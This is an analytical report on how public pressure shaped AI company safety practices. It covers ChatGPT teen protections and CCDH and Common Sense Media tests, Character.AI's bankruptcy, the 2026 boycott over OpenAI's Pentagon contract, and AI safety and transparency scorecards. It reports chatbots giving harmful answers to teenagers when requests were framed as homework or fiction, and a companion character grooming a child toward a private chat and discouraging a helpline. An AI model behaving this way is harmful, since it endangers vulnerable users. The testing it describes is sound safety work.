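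| OpenAI's announcement | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025: how ChatGPT responds to distress | The Raine family sued the same day |
| 29 September 2025: parental controls, with alerts | Parents had testified in Congress 13 days earlier |
| 13 July 2026: alerts when OpenAI bans a linked teenager for violent activity | News of a subpoena from several states had come out a month earlier |
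| 18 August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | The states' investigation was two months old |

In each case the pressure came first or on the same day, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. Some of the work had probably begun earlier, since 34 days is a short time to build an alert system and train people to run it. By June 2026 OpenAI also had investors to think about, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public when the states' subpoena arrived, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

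### Which answers improved

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. In 2026 OpenAI reported that giving GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, a summary of relevant safety context improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI designed these tests itself, so they aren't independent measures.

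Outside testers confirm part of the improvement. On the day the Raines sued, a study in the journal *Psychiatric Services* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided the riskiest questions about suicide but answered less extreme ones inconsistently, according to the Associated Press (2025). In November 2025 Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested leading chatbots with a Stanford laboratory. It found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions. Companies seem to have improved most on the fault that had led to lawsuits and press coverage, much as carmakers first strengthened the side of the car that IIHS tested.

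Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute repeated the exercise when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. Its testers ran the same prompts, more than 4,000 in all, on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch. They confirmed that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and found that it generally gave no instructions for suicide or self-harm. But after the launch it failed to give a crisis referral in more than one in four cases where testers thought a teenager needed one, and some protections had become worse. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, dated 7 October 2026, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

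The before-and-after design has no untreated group. If OpenAI changed the underlying model between the two rounds, the testers would have attributed the effect of that change to the new teenage mode. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped to separate the two effects.

OpenAI responded that its own, larger dataset showed more helpline messages reaching under-18s during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings can be true. If ChatGPT showed a helpline in 80 of 100 crises one month and in 140 of 200 the next, it would show 60 more helplines, but the share of crises it missed would rise from 20% to 30%.

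The company had also promised that ChatGPT would not imply that it had feelings for a young user. The institute found that it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Slides on the EU's Better Internet for Kids (2026) site report that in CCDH's tests, GPT-5 offered to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for the older model, which makes the promise hard to reconcile with the product.

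### Whether alerts reach parents

Only someone who plays both the parent and the child can test an alert. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour at a time, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the total in its title. That ratio overstates the problem, because nobody would want a separate alert for every message, but the lack of any alert from the newly linked accounts is a serious failure.

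According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI called the findings inaccurate, saying that most of the alert testing had probably taken place before the controls were fully active, since linking two accounts can take several hours. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which would, if anything, give it a motive to be lenient.

A second test largely avoids OpenAI's objection. CCDH, which now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm, linked four pairs of parent and teenage accounts, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October, its researchers asked the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse from each teenage account, all registered to 13-year-olds. Alerts reached the British and Irish parents within 15 minutes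 of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days, according to Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reported CCDH's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That fits the count of three alerts over 120 conversations, but a parent needs only one alert to know that something is wrong. Two of the four families got a warning about suicide and self-harm, and none got one about eating disorders. Four families are too few to estimate the alert rate, since the usual 95% interval for the true share, given two of four, runs from about 7% to 93%.

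If new accounts had an even chance of triggering an alert, the chance of none in 13 would be about one in 8,000. So either unfinished linking spoiled much of the institute's test, or the two groups' conversations differed in a way that affected the software's response, or OpenAI improved the alerts in the week between the report and CCDH's test. The warnings within 15 minutes also show that an account doesn't always need weeks of history to trigger one. None of these explanations accounts for the two parents who heard nothing.

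CCDH's researchers also judged the answers themselves and rated 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often presenting them as homework or fiction, which raised the number of conversations with harmful answers to 98 (82%). OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The questions were deliberately hard, so 41% is not the share of harmful answers an ordinary teenager would see. CCDH also has a stake in the result, since Oregon sued OpenAI the week before publication and CCDH says its earlier research is helping the state's case.

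The fall from more than half in 2025 to 41% in 2026 is not clear evidence of progress, because the tests used different accounts, different numbers of answers and possibly different standards of harm. The 2026 figure is also based on 120 answers, which gives it a margin of error of about nine points.

For a parent, the reliability of alerts is a credence quality, because an empty inbox can mean that nothing happened or that the system missed it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 linked teenagers have a dangerous conversation in a given month, and that OpenAI never sends an alert by mistake. If half of those conversations trigger an alert, 5 of the 995 parents who hear nothing have a teenager who had one. The chance of a dangerous conversation is then 0.5% for a parent who gets no alert, compared with 1% for all linked parents. If nine in ten triggered an alert, it would be 0.1%. Parents see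 the same announcement in both cases.

### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that software flags worrying conversations and trained staff decide whether to contact a parent. Human review should prevent some false alarms, which could embarrass a teenager who had only asked a question, or put one at risk from a hostile parent. It also creates a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Only OpenAI could reveal whether the American and Canadian alerts failed because the software flagged nothing or because no reviewer acted.

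Reviewers can also notice a danger without the warning reaching anyone who could help. OpenAI staff had flagged the account of the suspect in the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and the company banned it. In July 2026 OpenAI began to alert parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of its parental controls announcement. Two months earlier it had introduced a similar option for adults, who can name a friend or relative whom the company may notify, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

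None of this helps families who haven't linked their accounts. Common Sense Media pointed out in an earlier review that parents must know the controls exist, take time to set them up and get their teenager's agreement. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would predict users' ages from their behaviour and automatically move likely minors to safer settings. The institute's testers registered as adults and told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this but, over many days, never moved them to the safer settings. OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals and may need up to two weeks, during which it adds some weaker protections.

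Reporting a bad answer doesn't seem to do much either. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes sending the company examples of harmful content and getting a response to only one. Unlike unanswered hotel reviews, these reports aren't visible to other customers.

### Character.AI from lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI faced the same kind of accusation earlier. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had spent months in intimate conversations with its characters. The company announced new safety measures the same week, including a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line. In December two Texas families sued, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

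Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that, shortly after Garcia's lawsuit, journalists at Futurism found many characters on the app devoted to suicide. Their descriptions often advertised skill in prevention, but the characters drew users into scenes that romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a reporter from contacting a helpline. A parent browsing the app would have seen only the descriptions. Harrison Dupré calls the company's approach to safety deeply reactive, and the dates of its announcements support that.

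On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The day before, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Ending the chats was a more substantive response than a filter or a pop-up, because it removed the conversations in which a character could harm a child. It was also costly, since the app had been extremely popular with children. But the ban works only if the company knows which users are children, and the ChatGPT tests show how easily a false birth date can defeat an age check.

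There is little evidence on how well the ban worked. A document in the company's bankruptcy case quotes a character, supposedly aged 21, assuring a researcher who posed as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us". After the app filtered a message in their sexual exchange, the character tried to move the researcher to a private chat. If the exchange took place before the ban, it shows why the ban was needed but not how well it worked.

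Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than a billion dollars in 2023, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company reorganise or sell its assets under a court's protection. Harrison Dupré considers the failure unsurprising given the company's record, but the fact that bankruptcy followed two years of bad publicity doesn't establish that the publicity caused it. Legal bills, the loss of teenage users and the expense of running a chatbot could each have contributed, and even the first two differ from customers leaving because they distrusted the firm.

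Disney has bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology, without access to user data. The opening bid for the remaining assets, which include the app, the accounts and the chats, is $10 million in cash. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and Character.AI did not name the investment fund behind it until 24 November. The deal depends on a court order that would let Character.AI transfer the chats without asking users again.

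## The 2026 ChatGPT boycott and OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In late February 2026 OpenAI came under pressure from ordinary users as well as from families and lawmakers. Many users deleted ChatGPT after the company agreed to supply the US military, and OpenAI announced stricter terms within three days. It published wording from before and after the change, so outsiders can compare the protesters' objections with what the company changed.

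### From Anthropic's refusal to OpenAI's deal

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that can decide to strike without direct human oversight.

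In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On the 27th the Trump administration called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, though Hegseth did not make the formal determination until 3 March.

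Late that same Friday, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that the company had its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Altman said the deal respected the principles Anthropic had been defending on domestic surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI published excerpts from the contract on Saturday in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which probably explains why some accounts date the deal to the 28th.

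### How many people left

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday 28 February, compared with an average day-to-day change of 9% over the previous 30 days. US downloads fell 13% on Saturday, and one-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in the US App Store a month earlier, rose to first.

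The 775% jump in one-star reviews on Saturday, the largest of these percentages, involved only a few hundred people, fewer than any of the other changes. One-star reviews doubled again on Sunday and rose by 480% on Monday, to just over 5,000, which implies about 50 on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday. Some of the other daily figures probably include an ordinary weekend dip. ChatGPT had 13% fewer daily users in the United States on Saturday than on Friday, but only 2% fewer than in the previous week.

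Deletions of the ChatGPT app outlasted the headlines, peaking in the week of 9–15 March at about three times their usual level, according to *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also from Sensor Tower. By then OpenAI's stricter terms were a week old, so the new wording had not ended the protest.

These percentages do not show how many people left unless the usual number of deletions is known. For example, if one American user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, and that rate had tripled on all 16 days from 28 February to 15 March, an additional 3.2% of users would have deleted it, and some of those would have kept using the website.

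OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users worldwide in February, according to The American Bazaar. Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) notes that the boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed on its website that 4 million people had joined by mid-June, about 0.4% of that total. In the same week, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) gave the campaign's figure as 700,000 pledges to cancel. Both figures come from the campaign and may count different things. Neither isolates opposition to the Pentagon deal, because QuitGPT was also campaigning against political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and against the company's growing power.

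### Usage in the following months

ChatGPT's share of people using AI assistants fell below 50% for the first time in March and was 46.4% at the end of May. Google's Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. In the United States, Claude's share rose from 4.4% in May 2025 to nearly 14% a year later.

ChatGPT's user numbers kept growing, and in May its app became the fastest ever to reach a billion monthly users. Its share fell because its rivals grew faster, and Gemini had been catching up since before the boycott. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that visits to ChatGPT's website fell 5.6% in December while visits to Gemini's rose 28.4%. Pearl lists other troubles in the same months, including new advertisements in ChatGPT and a shift towards business customers.

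The boycott's clearest trace is in Claude's downloads, which exceeded ChatGPT's every day from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, but by much less than before March. The boycott therefore seems to have brought Claude a lasting gain, mostly among Americans, and to have driven away only a small part of ChatGPT's audience. Sensor Tower's figures don't show how much of Claude's gain, if any, came from its own improvements during the spring.

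### What boycotts usually achieve

Boycotts seldom work by cutting sales. Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, found that boycotts of American companies were more likely to win concessions when they attracted a lot of media attention and when the target's reputation was already declining. A boycott of ChatGPT by a fraction of a percent of its users could therefore still matter to OpenAI, because news of people deleting the app reached far more people than the campaign did.

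McDonnell and King found in *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013) that firms facing a boycott made more prosocial claims, which are public statements of commitment to socially approved causes. The increase was larger when the boycott drew more coverage. Such claims can dilute the bad publicity while leaving the disputed practice unchanged.

In its 2 March update, OpenAI said that the Pentagon "shares our commitment" on domestic surveillance and that OpenAI would join a working group on privacy and national security. But the update also adds contract terms, which could do more than these statements if they bind the Pentagon.

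### The terms before and after

The first published version of the Pentagon contract let the military use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Its limits mostly referred to existing law, and OpenAI added to them on 2 March.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Changed on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
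| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "understands" the new limit to cover deliberate tracking with such data |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Must follow existing law when handling private information | Pentagon affirms that they will not use the service without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | Models may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
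| Other high-stakes decisions | Models may not take them where the same rules require human approval | No change |

The row on bought data is the most important. US agencies can lawfully buy records such as phone locations from data brokers, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026), and AI could analyse them on a scale that amounts to mass surveillance. A contract that forbids only unlawful surveillance does not prevent this. According to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026), Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees, and disagreement over surveillance helped end its talks.

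If an analyst bought a month of location records for every phone in a city and asked the model to list everyone who attended a protest, the original terms might have allowed it, since the purchase is lawful. The amended terms appear to forbid it, because the analyst would be deliberately tracking Americans. But if the analyst were looking for a foreign agent and the model mapped the movements of 5,000 Americans in the process, the Pentagon could argue that it never meant to track them, and the amended terms might not apply.

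The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticizes the amended version for this gap and calls terms such as "intentional", "deliberate" and "unconstrained" "weasel words". It points out that the US government has for years described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental to foreign surveillance, so a ban on "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance may stop little. EFF also asks who decides what counts as "unconstrained" monitoring, a word OpenAI kept from the original version.

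Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, was more positive, calling the new language a significant improvement on surveillance. He said that it did not address autonomous weapons and was not presented as doing so. The two verdicts are compatible, since a clause can close a contract's largest gap and still leave a determined agency room to argue.

OpenAI's defence relies partly on arrangements outside the contract's wording. It runs the models in its own cloud and controls their safety filters, and engineers with security clearance work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that the models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they do not run on the weapons. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for people or machines elsewhere, so keeping models in the cloud is a stronger safeguard against self-contained drones than against automated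 targeting in general.

OpenAI also says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them. The published clauses show this clearly only for a 2023 directive on testing autonomous weapons, which they cite by date. The ban on independently directing such weapons applies where "Department policy requires human control", but the clause gives no date for that policy, which the department itself writes.

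### Whether the amendment was signed and kept

OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it when it appeared, according to sources quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. OpenAI has not released the full contract. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, first promised to explain the terms more fully, then told a critic on X that she was not obliged to share contract language, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

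The promise about intelligence agencies is the hardest to check because OpenAI has not published a clause containing it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract. Carson co-founded a political fundraising group that receives money from Anthropic, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also thought that only releasing the contract could settle the matter.

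In September 2026 The Intercept published contract papers obtained through a lawsuit. They include an amendment dated 27 February, in which the government had blacked out the whole of a section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept's reports on the papers do not mention the wording of 2 March. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. This statement repeats the company's original red lines but does not confirm the new clauses.

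One of the papers described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. This raised further doubt because OpenAI presents its control over safeguards as a main protection. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the paper was the signed version but withdrew the statement hours later. OpenAI says it was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. In the February amendment, the text under the same heading is blacked out.

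Nothing public shows whether the Pentagon has kept to the terms. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, but OpenAI is a party to the contract, so its findings would not be independent even if it published them. A supplier may also know less than its customers assume. The Intercept reported that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren. An army's use of an AI model on a classified network is a credence quality, because people outside the network, sometimes including the company that built the model, cannot verify it.

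### Staff and users

OpenAI faced pressure from its employees on the same weekend. Townhall reports that almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter, which Nolan describes as supporting Anthropic. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote on X that he did not think the deal was worth it. The Decoder attributes the new clauses to both the staff criticism and the cancelled accounts.

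The users who deleted ChatGPT probably influenced the amendment differently from the employees and outside lawyers. Deleting an app shows anger but doesn't identify a faulty clause, as the employees and lawyers did. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language left legitimate questions about new ways in which AI could enable legal surveillance. The amendment addressed those questions. Altman explained the change in a message to employees before sharing it on X, and admitted in the message that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This suggests that staff strongly influenced the content of the change, while the deletions and press coverage made delay more damaging. Both kinds of pressure peaked or began within the same three days, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

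Neither group obtained anything on autonomous weapons, although Anthropic's supporters cared about its limits on both autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Unlike a hotel repairing its own pipes, OpenAI needed the Pentagon's agreement to change the contract, and the Pentagon may have conceded points where it thought it was losing little. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language proved the dispute had never been about mass surveillance.

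### Which companies gained and lost

The boycott targeted OpenAI, the company in the headlines, but Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks, according to The Intercept. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in May the Pentagon listed Google among eight suppliers, alongside OpenAI and Microsoft. Google's Gemini nevertheless kept gaining users through the spring. A person who left ChatGPT for Gemini in protest had moved to another Pentagon supplier, perhaps without knowing it.

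Anthropic gained customers by refusing, but on 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of its products within 180 days. US Central Command had still used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, so the people who downloaded Claude that week were choosing a company that had played a part in the war.

Anthropic sued over two designations. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck one down and called the measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems.

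## Public scorecards for AI companies

People who deleted ChatGPT in protest knew about one contract, but most had no way to compare OpenAI's wider safety practices with those of the company they moved to. Public scorecards offer that comparison, as letter grades do for restaurant kitchens. Two have run for several editions, long enough to examine whether companies change their behavior after being graded. One grades how responsibly companies develop AI, and the other measures how much they disclose.

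### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sends each company a survey. It sorts the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then award letter grades by domain, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and then averages the domain scores. This edition came out in July 2026, and the institute's website listed no newer one in early December.

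| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F | 0.65 |
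| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of these grades differ by very little. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and one passage of the institute's report still lists the company as a C+. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, OpenAI would have earned a C+ overall had three of them given it a C+ instead of a C in a single domain. Its fall from C+ to C is therefore weak evidence that its conduct got worse.

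The larger changes in grade mean more. The three leaders rose during 2025 and then levelled off, and Meta climbed from an F to a D+. xAI and Z.ai ended lower than they began. The institute also changed its indicators, using 42 in the first edition, 33 in the second and 35 in the third. In 2026 it added one on serious incidents and one on military use, which probably count against companies with many users and defence contracts. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

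Meta is the most plausible example of a company that improved because it was graded. Reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. But California now requires large developers to publish such a framework, and the institute links recent updates at Meta and four other companies to approaching American and European deadlines. Because the index grades all the leading developers, there is no ungraded one to compare Meta with.

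Progress has been slowest on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In summer 2025 no company scored above a D, and a year later none scored above a D+. None of the nine companies had published a plan with a numerical estimate of the chance that its control measures would fail.

### A transparency score that rose and fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their main model, such as the sources of its training data and the rules for using it. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The researchers changed their method between editions, so the rise and fall may not mean that companies disclosed more and then less.

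The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used only information that companies had already published. For the 2024 index, companies were asked to submit reports, which were then published, so a company could earn points for facts that nobody outside it had seen before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in scores.

In 2025 the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They made several harder to satisfy. For example, a company could once earn a point for stating that its model generates text, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. IIHS similarly made its side test harder after nearly every car had passed it. In both cases, scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

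The list of companies changed too. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49. Adding the newcomers therefore explains about half of the fall in the overall average, and the loss of companies that dropped out explains some of the rest.

Wan and colleagues list the changes for six companies that they scored in both years.

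| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Submitted its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | No |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Yes |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Yes |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | No |

Mistral's steep fall may partly reflect its decision not to submit a report. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, against 25 for the others, whose practices the researchers had to reconstruct from public sources. This can't explain Meta's fall, because Meta submitted a report in both years. Amazon, Google and OpenAI also did so and faced the same harder indicators, but their scores fell by an average of about 7 points. Meta's score fell 22 points more than that average. The new indicators may have suited Meta less well than the other three companies, but the gap is large enough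 to suggest that Meta became less open. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta went from first place in 2023 to last.

A few comparisons are unaffected by the change of indicators. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although its overall score was far above its 2023 level.

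The clearest evidence that grading has an effect comes from the weeks before the scores are published. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Some of that gain came from companies pointing out information that the researchers had missed, but some companies published new information.

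This influence works only on companies that engage. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. One that declined argued that such transparency does not suit a company that sells to businesses. But the top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose customers have a practical reason to ask how a model was made. The five large American developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, all finished in the middle, between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one.

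### What earns a point

Both scorecards mostly reward companies for what they publish. The table sorts the scorecards' indicators by type of evidence. A few of the institute's indicators could fit in more than one row, so the counts are approximate.

| Evidence behind the indicator | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the model's behaviour by outsiders | 4 | 0 |
| Outside records of the company's conduct | 4 | 0 |
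| Material that the company publishes or releases, practices it reports, and pledges it signs | 29 | 100 |

The four tests in the AI Safety Index are public safety benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM Safety, all in one domain that counts for a sixth of the overall grade. They are the closest thing in either scorecard to a crash test. But developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark, and one reviewer thought passing these tests showed only "basic functionality". The outside records cover serious incidents, military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and lobbying on AI laws.

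Meta's treatment of whistleblowers shows how far a company's conduct can differ from its written policy. Reviewers found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. A scorecard based only on the policy would have given Meta credit for protecting people who speak up.

Some indicators reward companies for having tests done, whatever the results. The AI Safety Index gives credit when outside experts test a model before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how that testing related to its internal use of the model, and it acknowledged that the outside tests finished after a period of broad internal use. The Transparency Index gives a point to companies that disclose how well their safety measures work. A developer whose filter stops 40% of attacks would earn the same point as one whose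 filter stops 99%, if both publish the figure.

The Transparency Index sets out to measure disclosure, so rewarding it is not a flaw. Some of its indicators also reward steps that make outside testing easier, such as releasing evaluation code or promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The risk is that readers take a high transparency score as evidence that a model is safe. The AI Safety Index is meant to measure more than disclosure, but the institute that publishes it acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Two of the index's 37 indicators also depend on companies' dealings with the institute. One rewards answering its survey, and the other rewards endorsing a call it organised in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.

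In the model of fixing and replying, such indicators raise the credit for visible work far more than they raise the share of a fix that the public can see. A few people can write a better policy in a few weeks. It can take a research team months to measure how often a model deceives its users and then reduce the rate, and most of the gain would not appear on either scorecard. Assessors have recently begun working inside some AI companies, where they can see more of this work.

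### Promises to the White House

The gap between a disclosure and a fix is clearest in security. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. One commitment was to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. The average company earned a little over half of the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, about which eleven had disclosed nothing by the end of 2024.

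Neither silence nor disclosure proves whether a company has kept its promise. A company might guard its weights well and see no reason to describe how. Wan and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, eight of the thirteen companies in their index described their measures against theft. The index had prompted some of these disclosures within about a year. Finding out whether the weights became harder to steal would take a simulated theft by outside specialists. The Future of Life Institute lists spending on weight security among the critical practices that it cannot assess, because companies rarely disclose it.

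### The weakened pledges to pause

Reviewers can at least easily compare a published promise with its replacement. Those for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop developing or withhold a model if its dangers exceeded their safeguards.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Wording by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up (2023) | Delay as needed, but only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
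| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put further deployment or development on hold, later softened to a plan that "may involve" doing so | No commitment to a hold |
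| Meta | Stop development at the critical risk level, and do not release a model at the high level | Develop or deploy "with mitigations" |

Anthropic's reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do. It argued that the danger remains if one careful company stops while the others continue, and that strong measures taken alone could be counterproductive. OpenAI allows itself the new flexibility only if it publicly acknowledges any change, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. The institute reports no explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta.

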